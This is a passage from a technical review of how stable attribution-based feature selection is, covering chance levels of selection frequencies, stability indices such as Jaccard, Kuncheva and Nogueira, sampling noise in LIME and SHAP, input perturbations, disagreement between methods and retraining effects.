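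The strictness of this rule depends on what "passed" means, which the paper describes in two ways. In the methods section, a region's average must exceed the percentile threshold, but in the results section, the region only needs to have a score. If the second description is right, one surviving voxel could be enough. If the surviving 0.5% of voxels were scattered at random, a region of n voxels would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches 99% at about 920 voxels. At the 1.5 mm resolution of these scans, that is about 3 cubic centimetres, roughly the volume of one hippocampus. Real scores cluster, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that a 99% requirement can be easy for a large region to meet. The looser description fits the results better, because the retained regions include the insula and several other cortical areas even though the paper describes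 cortical relevance as almost null in general.

*Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson's Disease* (Choi, Jo and Jeong, 2026) combines feature sets by counting how often each feature was selected across training runs. The data came from force sensors under the feet of 93 patients and 73 healthy people. The 36 input features were the mean and standard deviation of each of 16 sensor readings and of the total force under each foot. The team split the participants into training, validation and test groups five times and trained three architectures. They kept the top 20% of features by integrated gradients in each run, and the consensus set included every feature kept in at least 20% of the runs.

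That 20% threshold equals the average selection frequency that a top 20% rule produces on pure noise. The chance that a feature passes at random depends on the number of runs, and the paper is unclear about that number. It refers to "all five experiments" but defines the total as the number of splits times the number of models, which is 15. With five runs, a feature passes if it is selected at least once. If each run independently selected 20% of the features at random, a given feature would pass with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

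More generally, if M independent runs each select a feature with probability p, the number of selections follows a binomial distribution:

P(selected exactly c times) = [M! / (c! (M − c)!)] × pᶜ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᶜ

Adding up the probabilities from the threshold upwards gives the chance that one feature passes, and multiplying by 36 gives the expected size of a consensus set made of noise:

| Minimum frequency | Chance per feature, 5 runs | Expected features, 5 runs | Chance per feature, 15 runs | Expected features, 15 runs |
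|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 24 | 0.60 | 22 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 9.5 | 0.061 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 0.058 | 2.1 | 0.0008 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.0067 | 0.24 | 0.000001 | below 0.001 |

So random selection would pass well over half of the features under either reading. The figures for 15 runs are also too optimistic at the higher thresholds because the runs are not independent. Three architectures were trained on each split, and any two splits share about 70% of their training subjects on average.

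Choi and colleagues then tested for group differences in the raw measurements and reported three features, all standard deviations of single sensors. Since the frequency threshold excludes so little, the statistical test may account for most of the selection. The individual frequencies, which the study plots, are more informative than the threshold, because a feature selected in all five runs would be harder to explain by chance than one selected in a single run. Measures of variability tend to rank above the means.

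### Many subjects, one model

Frequencies over subjects often look much more impressive, because a study may have hundreds of subjects. Suppose a rule keeps the top 5% of features in each of 100 subjects. The binomial formula gives each feature an expected count of 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A feature selected in 50 subjects would be about 20 standard deviations above the expected count, which seems to rule out chance.

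A linear model is a counterexample to this reasoning. Its output is f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, so the gradient with respect to feature i is wᵢ for every subject. Ranking by gradient size therefore selects the same features in everyone, which gives them a selection frequency of 100% and all other features 0%. This happens even if the weights are random and the model has learned nothing. If 500 of 10,000 features are selected, all 500 would reach 100%, and recruiting more subjects would not change the result.

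The expected count is still 5, but a feature now has a 5% chance of being selected in all 100 subjects and a 95% chance of being selected in none. The binomial formula assumes that selections are independent across subjects. Here, the first subject's set determines all the others, so the 100 maps amount to one observation of the model.

Integrated gradients scores vary between subjects in a linear model, because each score is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), but the shared weights can still determine the ranking. For example, if the baseline is zero and two voxels have weights of 3 and 2, with values between 0.9 and 1.1 in every scan, the first voxel scores between 2.7 and 3.3 and the second between 1.8 and 2.2, so their order is the same in every subject. Aligned brain scans with an all-zero baseline, such as those of Dolci and colleagues, may partly resemble this case. A deep network's gradients vary with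 the input, which weakens the effect, but all of its maps come from the same trained weights.

Replacing the count with a significance test does not remove the problem. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* compares the maps of patients and healthy people with a t-test at every voxel, then counts the significant voxels in each region. In a linear model with integrated gradients, a voxel's score is multiplied by the same weight wᵢ for every subject. Multiplying all values by the same non-zero number leaves a two-sided p-value unchanged, so the test would give the same p-value for a weight of 3, a weight of 0.001, or a t-test on the scans themselves. The schizophrenia study applied Grad-CAM to a deep network, so the match would not be exact, but a small p-value may still reflect differences between the scans more than the network's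 reliance on them.

Partial dependence between maps also matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the selection of a feature in one subject and its selection in another, over repeated training of models on data with nothing to find. The variance of the selection frequency is then

p(1 − p) × [1 + (M − 1)ρ] / M

so M subjects carry as much information as M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 100 subjects are worth 4.8 independent subjects, and 1,000 are worth 5.0. The standard deviation of the frequency for 100 subjects rises from 2.2 to about 10 percentage points.

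Maps from a single model are not enough to estimate ρ, because they all reflect whatever that model happened to learn. A study with ten models and 100 subjects should therefore report the frequency over subjects separately for each model, instead of pooling 1,000 maps into one percentage. If a feature is selected for every subject in five models and for none in the other five, the pooled figure of 50% would suggest that it matters for half of the subjects, when its selection depends entirely on the model.

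## How is the agreement between selected sets measured?

Researchers measure the agreement between selected sets with a stability index, which summarizes a collection of sets in a single number. Selection frequencies, by contrast, describe one feature at a time. The meaning of both depends on what changed between the sets, such as the subject, the fold or the seed.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 stability indices in the literature. They warn that having so many may lead researchers, perhaps unintentionally, to choose the one that makes their own method look most stable.

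### Overlap, Jaccard and chance

For two sets A and B of k features each, the overlap fraction is |A ∩ B| / k, the share of one set that also appears in the other. The Jaccard index, which Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, applied to this problem, divides by the number of features in either set:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Both measures run from 0 to 1. For sets of equal size, an overlap fraction of o corresponds to a Jaccard index of o / (2 − o), so an overlap of 50% gives 0.33. With more than two sets, researchers usually average over all pairs.

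Neither measure is zero for sets chosen at random. If B is a random set, each of its k features has a probability of k/d of also being in A. The two sets therefore share k²/d features on average, which makes the expected overlap fraction k/d. Two random sets that each hold a quarter of the features overlap by 25% and have a Jaccard index of about 0.14. The chance level rises steeply with the size of the sets:

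| Share of features selected | Overlap by chance | Jaccard by chance (many features) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.14 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |

Uncorrected Jaccard values are still common. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Akazan and Mbingui, 2025) uses them to compare folds when keeping 20%, 40% or 60% of the features, although the overlap expected by chance differs greatly between these proportions. *Bayesian and Classical Feature Ranking for Interpretable BLDC Fault Diagnosis* (Bauer and Baranowski, 2026) ranks measurements that help to detect faults in electric motors. One ranking method reaches a "perfect" Jaccard index of 1.000 with 13 selected features, but any ranking would have done so because there were only 13 features to choose from.

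### The Kuncheva index

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for chance by measuring how far the overlap rises above its expected value, as a share of the furthest it could rise. If two sets of k features share r of them, the index is

I = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

Identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0 on average. A negative value means the sets share fewer features than expected by chance.

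Kuncheva's example has two rankings of ten features. The top-three sets share two features, so the Kuncheva index is (2 − 0.9) / (3 − 0.9) = 0.52. The top-nine sets share eight, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.8. But any two sets of nine out of ten features must share at least eight, and the Kuncheva index is −0.11.

The correction can also change which method appears more stable. Bauer and Baranowski selected from 26 motor features and report a Jaccard index of 0.942 for a method that kept 20 features and 0.855 for one that kept five. If no two runs of the same method differed by more than one feature, these figures correspond to Kuncheva indices of about 0.87 and 0.89. The first method's apparent advantage therefore comes from its larger sets.

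The Kuncheva index requires every set to have the same size, so it suits a top-k rule but not a rule that keeps a fixed share of the total attribution.

### The Nogueira index

Nogueira and colleagues removed this restriction by working with selection frequencies instead of pairs of sets. For M sets, with πᵢ as the selection frequency of feature i and k̄ as the average set size, their index is

Φ = 1 − [ (1/d) Σᵢ sᵢ² ] / [ (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d) ], where sᵢ² = M/(M − 1) × πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)

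The quantity sᵢ² is the variance of feature i's selection. It is zero when all or none of the sets include the feature, and largest when half do. The denominator is the average variance expected if the features in each set were chosen at random, with set sizes unchanged.

The team designed the index to have five properties, and showed that none of the 15 earlier indices had all of them:

1. It has a value for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes. The only exceptions are the trivial cases in which every set is empty or every set contains all the features.
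2. It falls whenever the total variance of the selections rises, if the average set size stays the same.
3. Its limits do not depend on the number of features. The maximum is 1 and the minimum is −1/(M − 1), which approaches 0 as the number of sets grows.
4. It reaches its maximum if all the sets are identical, and only then.
5. Its expected value is 0 for random selection.

When all sets have the same size, Φ equals the average Kuncheva index over all pairs. It is also much faster to compute for large M because it doesn't require comparing every pair. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026) applies it to features selected by gradient saliency, with separate values for changes of seed and changes of fold.

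Suppose three maps of ten features give the sets {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}:

| Feature | Selection frequency | Variance sᵢ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4–10 | 0 | 0 |

The average variance is (2/3)/10 = 0.067, and random selection would give 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the Nogueira index is 1 − 0.067/0.16 = 0.58. The three pairs of sets have Jaccard indices of 1, 1/3 and 1/3, with a mean of 0.56.

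The two results are close but measure different things. A mean Jaccard index of 0.56 means that two sets share, on average, 56% of the features that appear in either, although no pair here is near that figure. The Nogueira index compares the average overlap fraction, 67%, with the 20% expected by chance. The observed overlap is 58% of the way from chance-level overlap to perfect agreement.

The mean Jaccard index of the same three sets is 0.56 whether there are four features or a thousand, but the Nogueira index rises from 0.33 with four features, where sets overlap easily by chance, to 0.67 with a thousand. Counting the empty voxels around the head as features therefore raises the Nogueira index without changing the selected sets, so d, the total number of features, should include only those that the rule could realistically have selected.

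### How precise is the index?

An index from a handful of sets is only an estimate of the value that many more sets would give. Nogueira and colleagues derive an approximate 95% confidence interval of Φ ± 1.96√v, where

v = (4/M²) Σₘ (uₘ − ū)²

uₘ = [ (1/d) Σ_{i in Sₘ} πᵢ − kₘk̄/d² + (Φ/2)(2kₘk̄/d² − kₘ/d − k̄/d + 1) ] / [ (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d) ]

Here kₘ is the size of set Sₘ, and ū is the average of the uₘ. If all the sets have the same size, only the sum of frequencies differs between them, so the interval widens when some sets contain mostly popular features and others contain rare ones.

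In the example, the frequencies in the three sets add up to 1.67, 1.67 and 1.33, which gives v = 0.013 and an interval from 0.36 to 0.81. Nogueira and colleagues use a scale from research on agreement between raters, in which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. The interval extends into both ranges, so three sets are far too few to tell whether this procedure is stable. They are also too few for the approximation to be reliable. In simulations with 100 sets, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

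The formula assumes that the sets are independent, but sets selected from folds that share training data or from maps of a single model are not.

### Correlated and neighbouring features

All of the indices so far count only exact matches, so they treat a near-identical substitute as a complete miss. In *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces*, Hamer and Dupont describe four runs that select {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 4}. Features 1 and 2 are strongly correlated, as are features 3 and 4, so every run captures essentially the same information. Yet the Kuncheva and Nogueira indices are only about 1/3 when there are many other features.

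A score of 1/3 is too low as a measure of how consistently the runs capture the same information. But for a laboratory that must decide which of two correlated genes to investigate, it is a useful warning that the runs disagree about which gene to select.

Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, extend the Nogueira index with a similarity cᵢⱼ for each pair of features:

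Φ_C = 1 − [ Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼsᵢⱼ ] / [ Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼs⁰ᵢⱼ ]

The covariance sᵢⱼ shows whether the sets tend to include features i and j together, and s⁰ᵢⱼ is its value under random selection. In the four runs, features 1 and 2 each have a variance of 1/3, but their covariance is −1/3 because each run includes exactly one of them. With a similarity of 1, the terms for this pair add up to 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0. The terms for features 3 and 4 also add up to 0, so the index rises to 1.

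This index can fail badly when runs select different numbers of correlated features. Hamer and Dupont consider two runs that share one ordinary feature, and each run also selects two ordinary features that the other does not. One run then selects a single feature from a group of identical features, while the other selects the whole group. Hamer and Dupont argue that the stability should be 1/2 regardless of the group's size. The adjusted index is 1/2 for a group of one but −4 for a group of ten, and it has no lower limit.

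Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, instead count similar features toward the overlap. For two sets A and B, their recommended measure counts the features found only in A that have a close match among those found only in B, and vice versa. It adds the smaller count to the overlap and then corrects for chance. They treat two features as a close match when their absolute correlation is at least 0.9. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.95 between features 2 and 3 would raise the score from 0.58 to 1, while a correlation of 0.89 would leave it at 0.58.

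The main drawback is computation time. Chance agreement now depends on which features resemble each other, so Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it from 10,000 random draws. An unadjusted index took less than a second on each of their four real datasets, while some of the adjusted versions took unacceptably long on the larger ones. A scan with a million voxels has about 500 billion pairs of voxels to compare, which is a reason to pool voxels into regions first.

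For images, a researcher could measure similarity by distance instead of correlation, and count two pixels as a match if they lie within a small distance of each other. Under exact matching, a vertical line one pixel wide that moves one pixel to the right has no overlap with its former position. But allowing a larger distance would also make unrelated selections look alike, so the study should report results for several distances.

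Pairwise similarity can't detect every substitution. A model might use a total in one run and the two parts that add up to it in another. If the parts are independent and have equal variance, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the total, even though the two together determine it exactly. Bommert and Rahnenführer note that no existing index accounts for equivalent sets of this kind.

Hamer and Dupont's own measure also takes into account how much each feature contributes to the model. It matches importance in one run with importance on similar features in the other, and the score is the largest total that can be matched. A group of identical features therefore counts the same whether the importance falls on one member or is spread over ten. Computing the measure requires solving an optimisation problem for every pair of runs, and it isn't corrected for chance. With equal importances and no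 similar features, it reduces to the overlap fraction, so random sets that each hold a quarter of the features would score 0.25.

### Order and sign

Set-based indices treat the highest-ranked feature and the one just above the cut as equals. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings from two maps without requiring a cut:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ δᵢ² / [ d(d² − 1) ]

Here δᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i, assuming no ties. Most features in a large map are unimportant, but this measure counts their order just as much as that of the important ones. Suppose two maps of 1,000 features have the same top ten in the same order, and the other 990 features are in random order. The rank correlation is about 0.03, although the top ten sets are identical. Conversely, if the maps agree everywhere except that the top 20 features are in reverse order, the rank correlation is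 above 0.999, but the top ten sets share no features. A study that reports a selected set therefore needs a set-based index, and rank correlation can only supplement it.

Sign must be checked separately, because two maps can select the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions. The simplest measure is the share of jointly selected features that have the same sign in both maps, which would average 50% if positive and negative signs were assigned at random with equal probability. For gene lists, Bommert and Rahnenführer describe an older score that counts a shared gene only if its activity changes in the same direction in both lists.

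Another option is to split each feature into a positive and a negative version before computing the Nogueira index. In the example with ten features, this gives 20 signed features and an index of 0.63 if all the signs agree. If feature 1 is positive in two maps and negative in the third, the index falls to 0.26. The calculation assumes that both signs are equally likely by chance, so it overstates agreement when nearly all scores are positive. This method also cannot be used with maps that contain only magnitudes.

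### Why agreement is not correctness

A rule that returns the same ten features for every map has a Nogueira index of 1, with a confidence interval of zero width, however arbitrary those features are. Correcting for chance does not lower the index, because the correction compares the agreement between the sets with the agreement expected from random selection, and this rule's sets are identical.

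Real procedures can have a milder form of the same problem. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline multiplies each voxel's average gradient by its brightness. Voxels that are bright in every scan are therefore more likely to be selected in every model, including untrained ones, so some of the agreement between models may come from the scans' brightness.

Stability can still be useful for choosing between procedures. Nogueira and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant features, using a regression method that drops features by setting their weights to zero. When the relevant features were highly correlated, the method tuned for predictive fit alone selected 12 irrelevant features and missed 38 relevant ones. The method tuned for both fit and stability selected no irrelevant features but missed 39 relevant ones.

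## How much does the set change when the model stays the same?

A selected set can change even if nobody retrains the model. The attribution method may draw random numbers, the input may differ slightly from the original, or a researcher may explain the same prediction with another method. More computation reduces only the variation from random numbers.

### Random sampling inside the method

LIME and most SHAP software rely on random samples, so their scores vary between runs around the values that unlimited sampling would give. Two features with similar scores can therefore swap ranks.

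Conti and colleagues derive a condition under which a swap is unlikely. Suppose features i and j have average scores μᵢ > μⱼ over many runs, with variances σᵢ² and σⱼ². If the scores vary independently, their difference has a mean of μᵢ − μⱼ and a variance of σᵢ² + σⱼ². A swap requires this difference to fall to zero or below, so it must miss its mean by at least μᵢ − μⱼ. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits the probability of such a large miss:

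P(swap) ≤ (σᵢ² + σⱼ²) / (μᵢ − μⱼ)²

The features therefore keep their order with probability at least 1 − ε whenever σᵢ² + σⱼ² ≤ ε(μᵢ − μⱼ)².

With a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.005 for each score, the bound is 0.00005 / 0.0004, or 12.5%. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the actual probability is only about 0.2%. The bound is much higher because it holds for any noise distribution. Independence is also doubtful in practice, since LIME computes all its scores from the same variants of the input. For correlated scores, the same argument works with the variance of their difference, which a researcher can estimate from repeated runs.

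A top-k set stays the same if every selected feature still outranks every unselected one, so the chance that the set changes is at most the sum of the bounds on each such pair's chance of swapping. Suppose the top three features are selected from the earlier map, with scores of 0.30, 0.22, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.01. The bounds for the 15 pairs sum to 27%, so at least 73% of runs should return the same set. Nearly half of that 27% comes from the two features on either side of the cut. If the noise is normal, they are the only pair with a noticeable chance of swapping.

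When a rule keeps a fixed share of the total attribution, the set stays the same only if the number of selected features also stays the same. With a 75% share, the running totals in the example leave a margin of at least 0.05 on both sides of the threshold, and the bound from Conti and colleagues gives at least a 68% chance of selecting four features again. With an 80% share, there is no margin, and the chance is about half.

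### How many samples are enough?

If each score is an average over n random samples, its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use this to estimate how many samples would separate two features at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 / gap)² × (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of a single sample for feature i. If both standard deviations are 0.2, ordering two features with a gap of 0.02 between their scores takes about 770 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.002 takes about 77,000. If two features have exactly equal scores, no number of samples will settle their order.

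Their StableSHAP algorithm therefore draws its extra samples for the features whose order is still uncertain. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) had already combined targeted sampling with a stopping rule. Its guarantee allows a feature into the top k if its score is within a chosen tolerance of the true top k. Goldwasser and Hooker consider this a limitation, but some tolerance is sensible when features are nearly tied, as long as the study reports the features that narrowly missed selection.

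Ordinary sampling often leaves even the top feature uncertain. Goldwasser and Hooker tested SHAP rankings for 30 of the 1,000 loan applicants in the German Credit dataset. At an error rate of 5%, they could not verify the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the stability of SHAP's feature rankings varies greatly between datasets. They ran SHAP five times per input on a fixed transformer model, each time filling in the absent features from a new sample of 100 training examples. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the leading feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, another loan dataset, two runs gave different leading features 42.9% of the time. The scores moved very little, but many were so close together that small changes altered the ranking. The set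 could change even when the model's prediction was confident.

Making the runs agree can also introduce an error. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random training examples with a few cluster averages, which greatly reduced the variation between runs. But the averages simplify the data, so SHAP then estimates a different quantity. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, they compared the top three features from each method with those from the full training data. The difference exceeded their reference level in 89% of comparisons with cluster averages and 6% with random examples.

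An exact algorithm, where one exists, avoids both problems. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* ran TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, ten times on one input and found no variation, although separately trained models still received different scores.

### Measuring the noise over repeated runs

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure called k-stability, which is the number of top-ranked features that repeated runs can reliably tell apart. For each feature, they estimate the distribution of its score over the runs. They then measure how far the distributions p and q of two features are apart:

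d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A ranking is k-stable for the largest k at which every pair of features in the top k has a distance of at least 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 means a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. With that gap, independent scores would swap places in about 3% of runs. The gap in the earlier example is 4 standard deviations, so the distance is 0.98.

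The team ran each method 50 times on each of 50 instances from four datasets. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested DiCE, which derives importance from changes to the input that would alter the prediction, and a generator of random scores. The results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, were as follows:

| Dataset | SHAP at least as stable as LIME | LIME at least as stable as SHAP | DiCE at least as stable as LIME | Random scores at least as stable as LIME |
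|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Heart Disease | 74% | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| Mobile | 96% | 16% | 18% | 0% |

Ties count for both methods, so the percentages for two opposite comparisons can add up to more than 100%. SHAP was almost deterministic on Churn and Diabetes. LIME's rankings were no more stable than random scores for up to a fifth of the instances, so a single LIME run is weak evidence for how the features rank.

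For a selected set, k-stability is stricter than necessary. If two features are tied but both are far above the rest, their order is unstable but the top-two set never changes. Conti, Parafita and Brando therefore also describe a group version that compares only selected features with unselected ones. On Churn, LIME's top six features formed a clearly separate group in about 60% of instances, compared with about 30% for the top four. A larger set can be more repeatable than a smaller one if a wider gap separates it from the unselected features.

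Weight of evidence, the measure that Conti and colleagues use, starts from the share of runs p that reproduce a reference set exactly. It compares the odds of p with the odds of a prior probability q:

WoE = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)]

For a reference set of k features, they set q = 1/2ᵏ, as if each feature had an even chance of being relevant. If 45 of 50 runs reproduce a set of three features, p is 0.9, q is 1/8 and the weight of evidence is 4.1. With ten features, the same 45 runs would give 9.1, so the measure is hard to compare between sets of different sizes. The prior q is also a poor match for p, because q is the probability that all k features are relevant, whether or not any others are, while p counts only runs that reproduce the set exactly.

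The weight of evidence is infinite if every run reproduces the set, but this does not make the set certain. After 50 matches in 50 runs, the true share of matching runs could still be as low as about 94%. Reporting p with the number of runs is safer.

Conti and colleagues tested the same four datasets with a rule that kept 80% of the total attribution, using the set selected from the average scores as the reference. SHAP returned this set in every run for all 50 instances of Churn and Diabetes, 41 of Mobile and 25 of Heart Disease. LIME did so for only 5 instances of Churn, 5 of Diabetes, none of Mobile and 11 of Heart Disease. In five Mobile instances, no LIME run reproduced the reference set, so average scores may produce a set that no single run returns. Increasing LIME's samples on Diabetes from 100 to 5,000 raised the weight of evidence.

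With an outside reference, the same formula measures agreement with that reference rather than stability. Conti and colleagues used sex and ticket class as the reference set for predicting the survival of 50 Titanic passengers. SHAP selected exactly these two features in every run for 23 passengers and in no run for the other 27. The weight of evidence was therefore plus infinity for the first group and minus infinity for the second, even though SHAP was perfectly repeatable in both.

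### Small changes to the input

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) provided early evidence that tiny changes to an image can alter its selected set. The paper's attack starts with the k highest-scoring pixels and adjusts the image in up to 300 small steps, each of which lowers the combined importance of those pixels. It then picks the image with the largest effect from those that the network still assigns to the original class. People cannot see the difference between this image and the original.

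The team tested 512 correctly classified photographs with simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. Even after random changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The deliberate attacks reduced this overlap much further. In one example, an attack moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a truck.

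The network's curvature explains this. A small change δ in the input changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. H is zero in a linear model, so the gradient map stays the same, but in a deep network thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the gradient. The top-k set changes only if some gradients change proportionally more than others.

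A simple case is f = max(x₁, x₂). At the input (1.00, 0.99), only x₁ has a non-zero gradient. Raising x₂ by 0.02 increases the output only from 1.00 to 1.01, but the top feature changes from x₁ to x₂, which now has the only non-zero gradient. Both maps are correct, because a small increase in x₁ would raise the output at the original input but not at the new one. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their attacks, and attribute the fragility to the network rather than to the saliency method.

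More computation does not remove this kind of change, because recomputing the exact gradients gives the same two results every time. Averaging gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input would give x₁ and x₂ roughly equal credit. A set selected from these averages would be more stable, but it would describe the model's behaviour around the input rather than at it.

We should also expect a new set when the prediction changes, because the map then explains a different output score. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore compare two maps only if the network predicts the same class for the original and the altered image. They rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or compressed them. In some conditions, the prediction differed in 99% of the image pairs, so without this filter nearly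 all the comparisons there would have been between explanations of different classes.

The table gives the study's results for ImageNet, the only one of its three datasets whose classes the networks were trained to recognize. Each figure is an average over four networks and all five types of change. GradientSHAP is a randomized relative of integrated gradients. Rank correlations are on the usual scale from −1 to 1, converted from the study's scale of 0 to 1.

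| Method | Jaccard index of the top 100 values | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| LIME | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Grad-CAM was clearly the most stable method, partly because its coarse map smooths out local changes. The Jaccard indices are low for all four methods, but they compare only the top 100 of 150,528 values, which is a very strict test. The test is especially unsuitable for LIME, which gives the same score to every pixel in a patch. An average patch here contains about 500 pixels, so the top 100 values are an arbitrary selection of tied values.

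The study also compares the maps of rotated and shifted images with the originals without realigning them. If an object moves 20 pixels to the right, a correct map should move with it, so this comparison would penalize a method for following the object. Moving the second map back before the comparison would fix this. The missing realignment may partly explain the finding that rotations and shifts disturb maps more than noise or brightness changes do.

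The study's figures for how many pairs passed the filter are also inconsistent. The highest rates for the five types of change average about 41%, but the reported average for ImageNet is 63%. How much each type of change contributes to the results is therefore unclear.

Even with the filter, some changes in the set may be correct. A network's confidence could fall from 95% to 40% while the predicted class stays the same, and the evidence behind the prediction may well have changed too. Researchers should therefore report the change in the output score as well as the class. For randomized methods such as LIME, they should also rerun the method on the unchanged input to find out how much of the difference is sampling noise.

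### A different attribution method

Disagreement between attribution methods is usually called the disagreement problem, after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). One of the paper's measures, feature agreement, is the fraction of top-k features that two methods share. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Suppose one method ranks A, B and C highest, another ranks A, C and D highest, and they agree on the sign of A but not of C. Feature agreement is then 2/3, while rank agreement and sign agreement are both 1/3. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlations were below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

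More recent measurements also show that agreement depends on how many top features are compared. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* applied SHAP and LIME to a credit-risk model and found that the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but disagreed on the first. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on 5,000 medical abstracts, using the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between their top 20 tokens (words or parts of words). The methods agreed well on clearly defined disease categories, where the model correctly classified 75–86% of abstracts. Agreement dropped markedly when the diagnosis was uncertain, and was weakest for a vague "general"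 category, where the model correctly classified only 6%. Low agreement may therefore be a useful warning that a prediction is unreliable, but five categories are too few to establish how reliable that warning is.

When attribution methods estimate different quantities, more computation does not remove their disagreement. *GRANITE* traces this disagreement to how methods treat absent features and credit interactions. It also shows that dependence between features can cause disagreement even without interactions.

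Consider the linear model f = x₁ + 0.3x₃, which does not use x₂ at all. All three features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, while x₃ is independent of both. For the input (1, 1, 1), the exact Shapley values depend on how the absent features are filled in:

| Absent features filled in | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the known features | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | x₁, x₃ |
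| With values plausible alongside the known features | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | x₁, x₂ |

In the second row, x₂ receives credit because its value helps predict x₁. Both sets are correct, but only the first consists of features the model uses. An analyst needs the first set to find which inputs would change the output, but may prefer the second to find which measurements carry information about it.

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative only if the methods share settings such as the baseline and the treatment of absent features. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output score and use the same features. The comparison by Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues does not fully pass this check, because its occlusion scores measure changes in a probability, while its gradient scores use the model's raw output before conversion to a probability.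 The two methods could therefore rank tokens differently even if both were computed perfectly.

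## How much does the set change when the model is retrained?

Retraining a model can change the selected feature set even if the data, attribution method and accuracy stay the same. The random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training examples and often which units dropout switches off at each step. Different seeds therefore produce different models, many of them about equally accurate. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

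### Changing only the random numbers

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes. For each dataset, they trained pools of 100 networks. Three pools each varied one source (the starting weights, the order of the examples or the dropout), and a fourth varied all three. They then compared the maps of models whose accuracy was within 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best in the pool, depending on the margin used. They compared maps only for inputs that both models assigned to the same class, and measured the overlap of the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features.

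On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally lowered the overlap most, and changing everything at once had a similar effect. Reshuffling the examples or changing the dropout left the maps more alike. A study that retrains from the same starting weights and only reshuffles the data will therefore tend to overstate stability.

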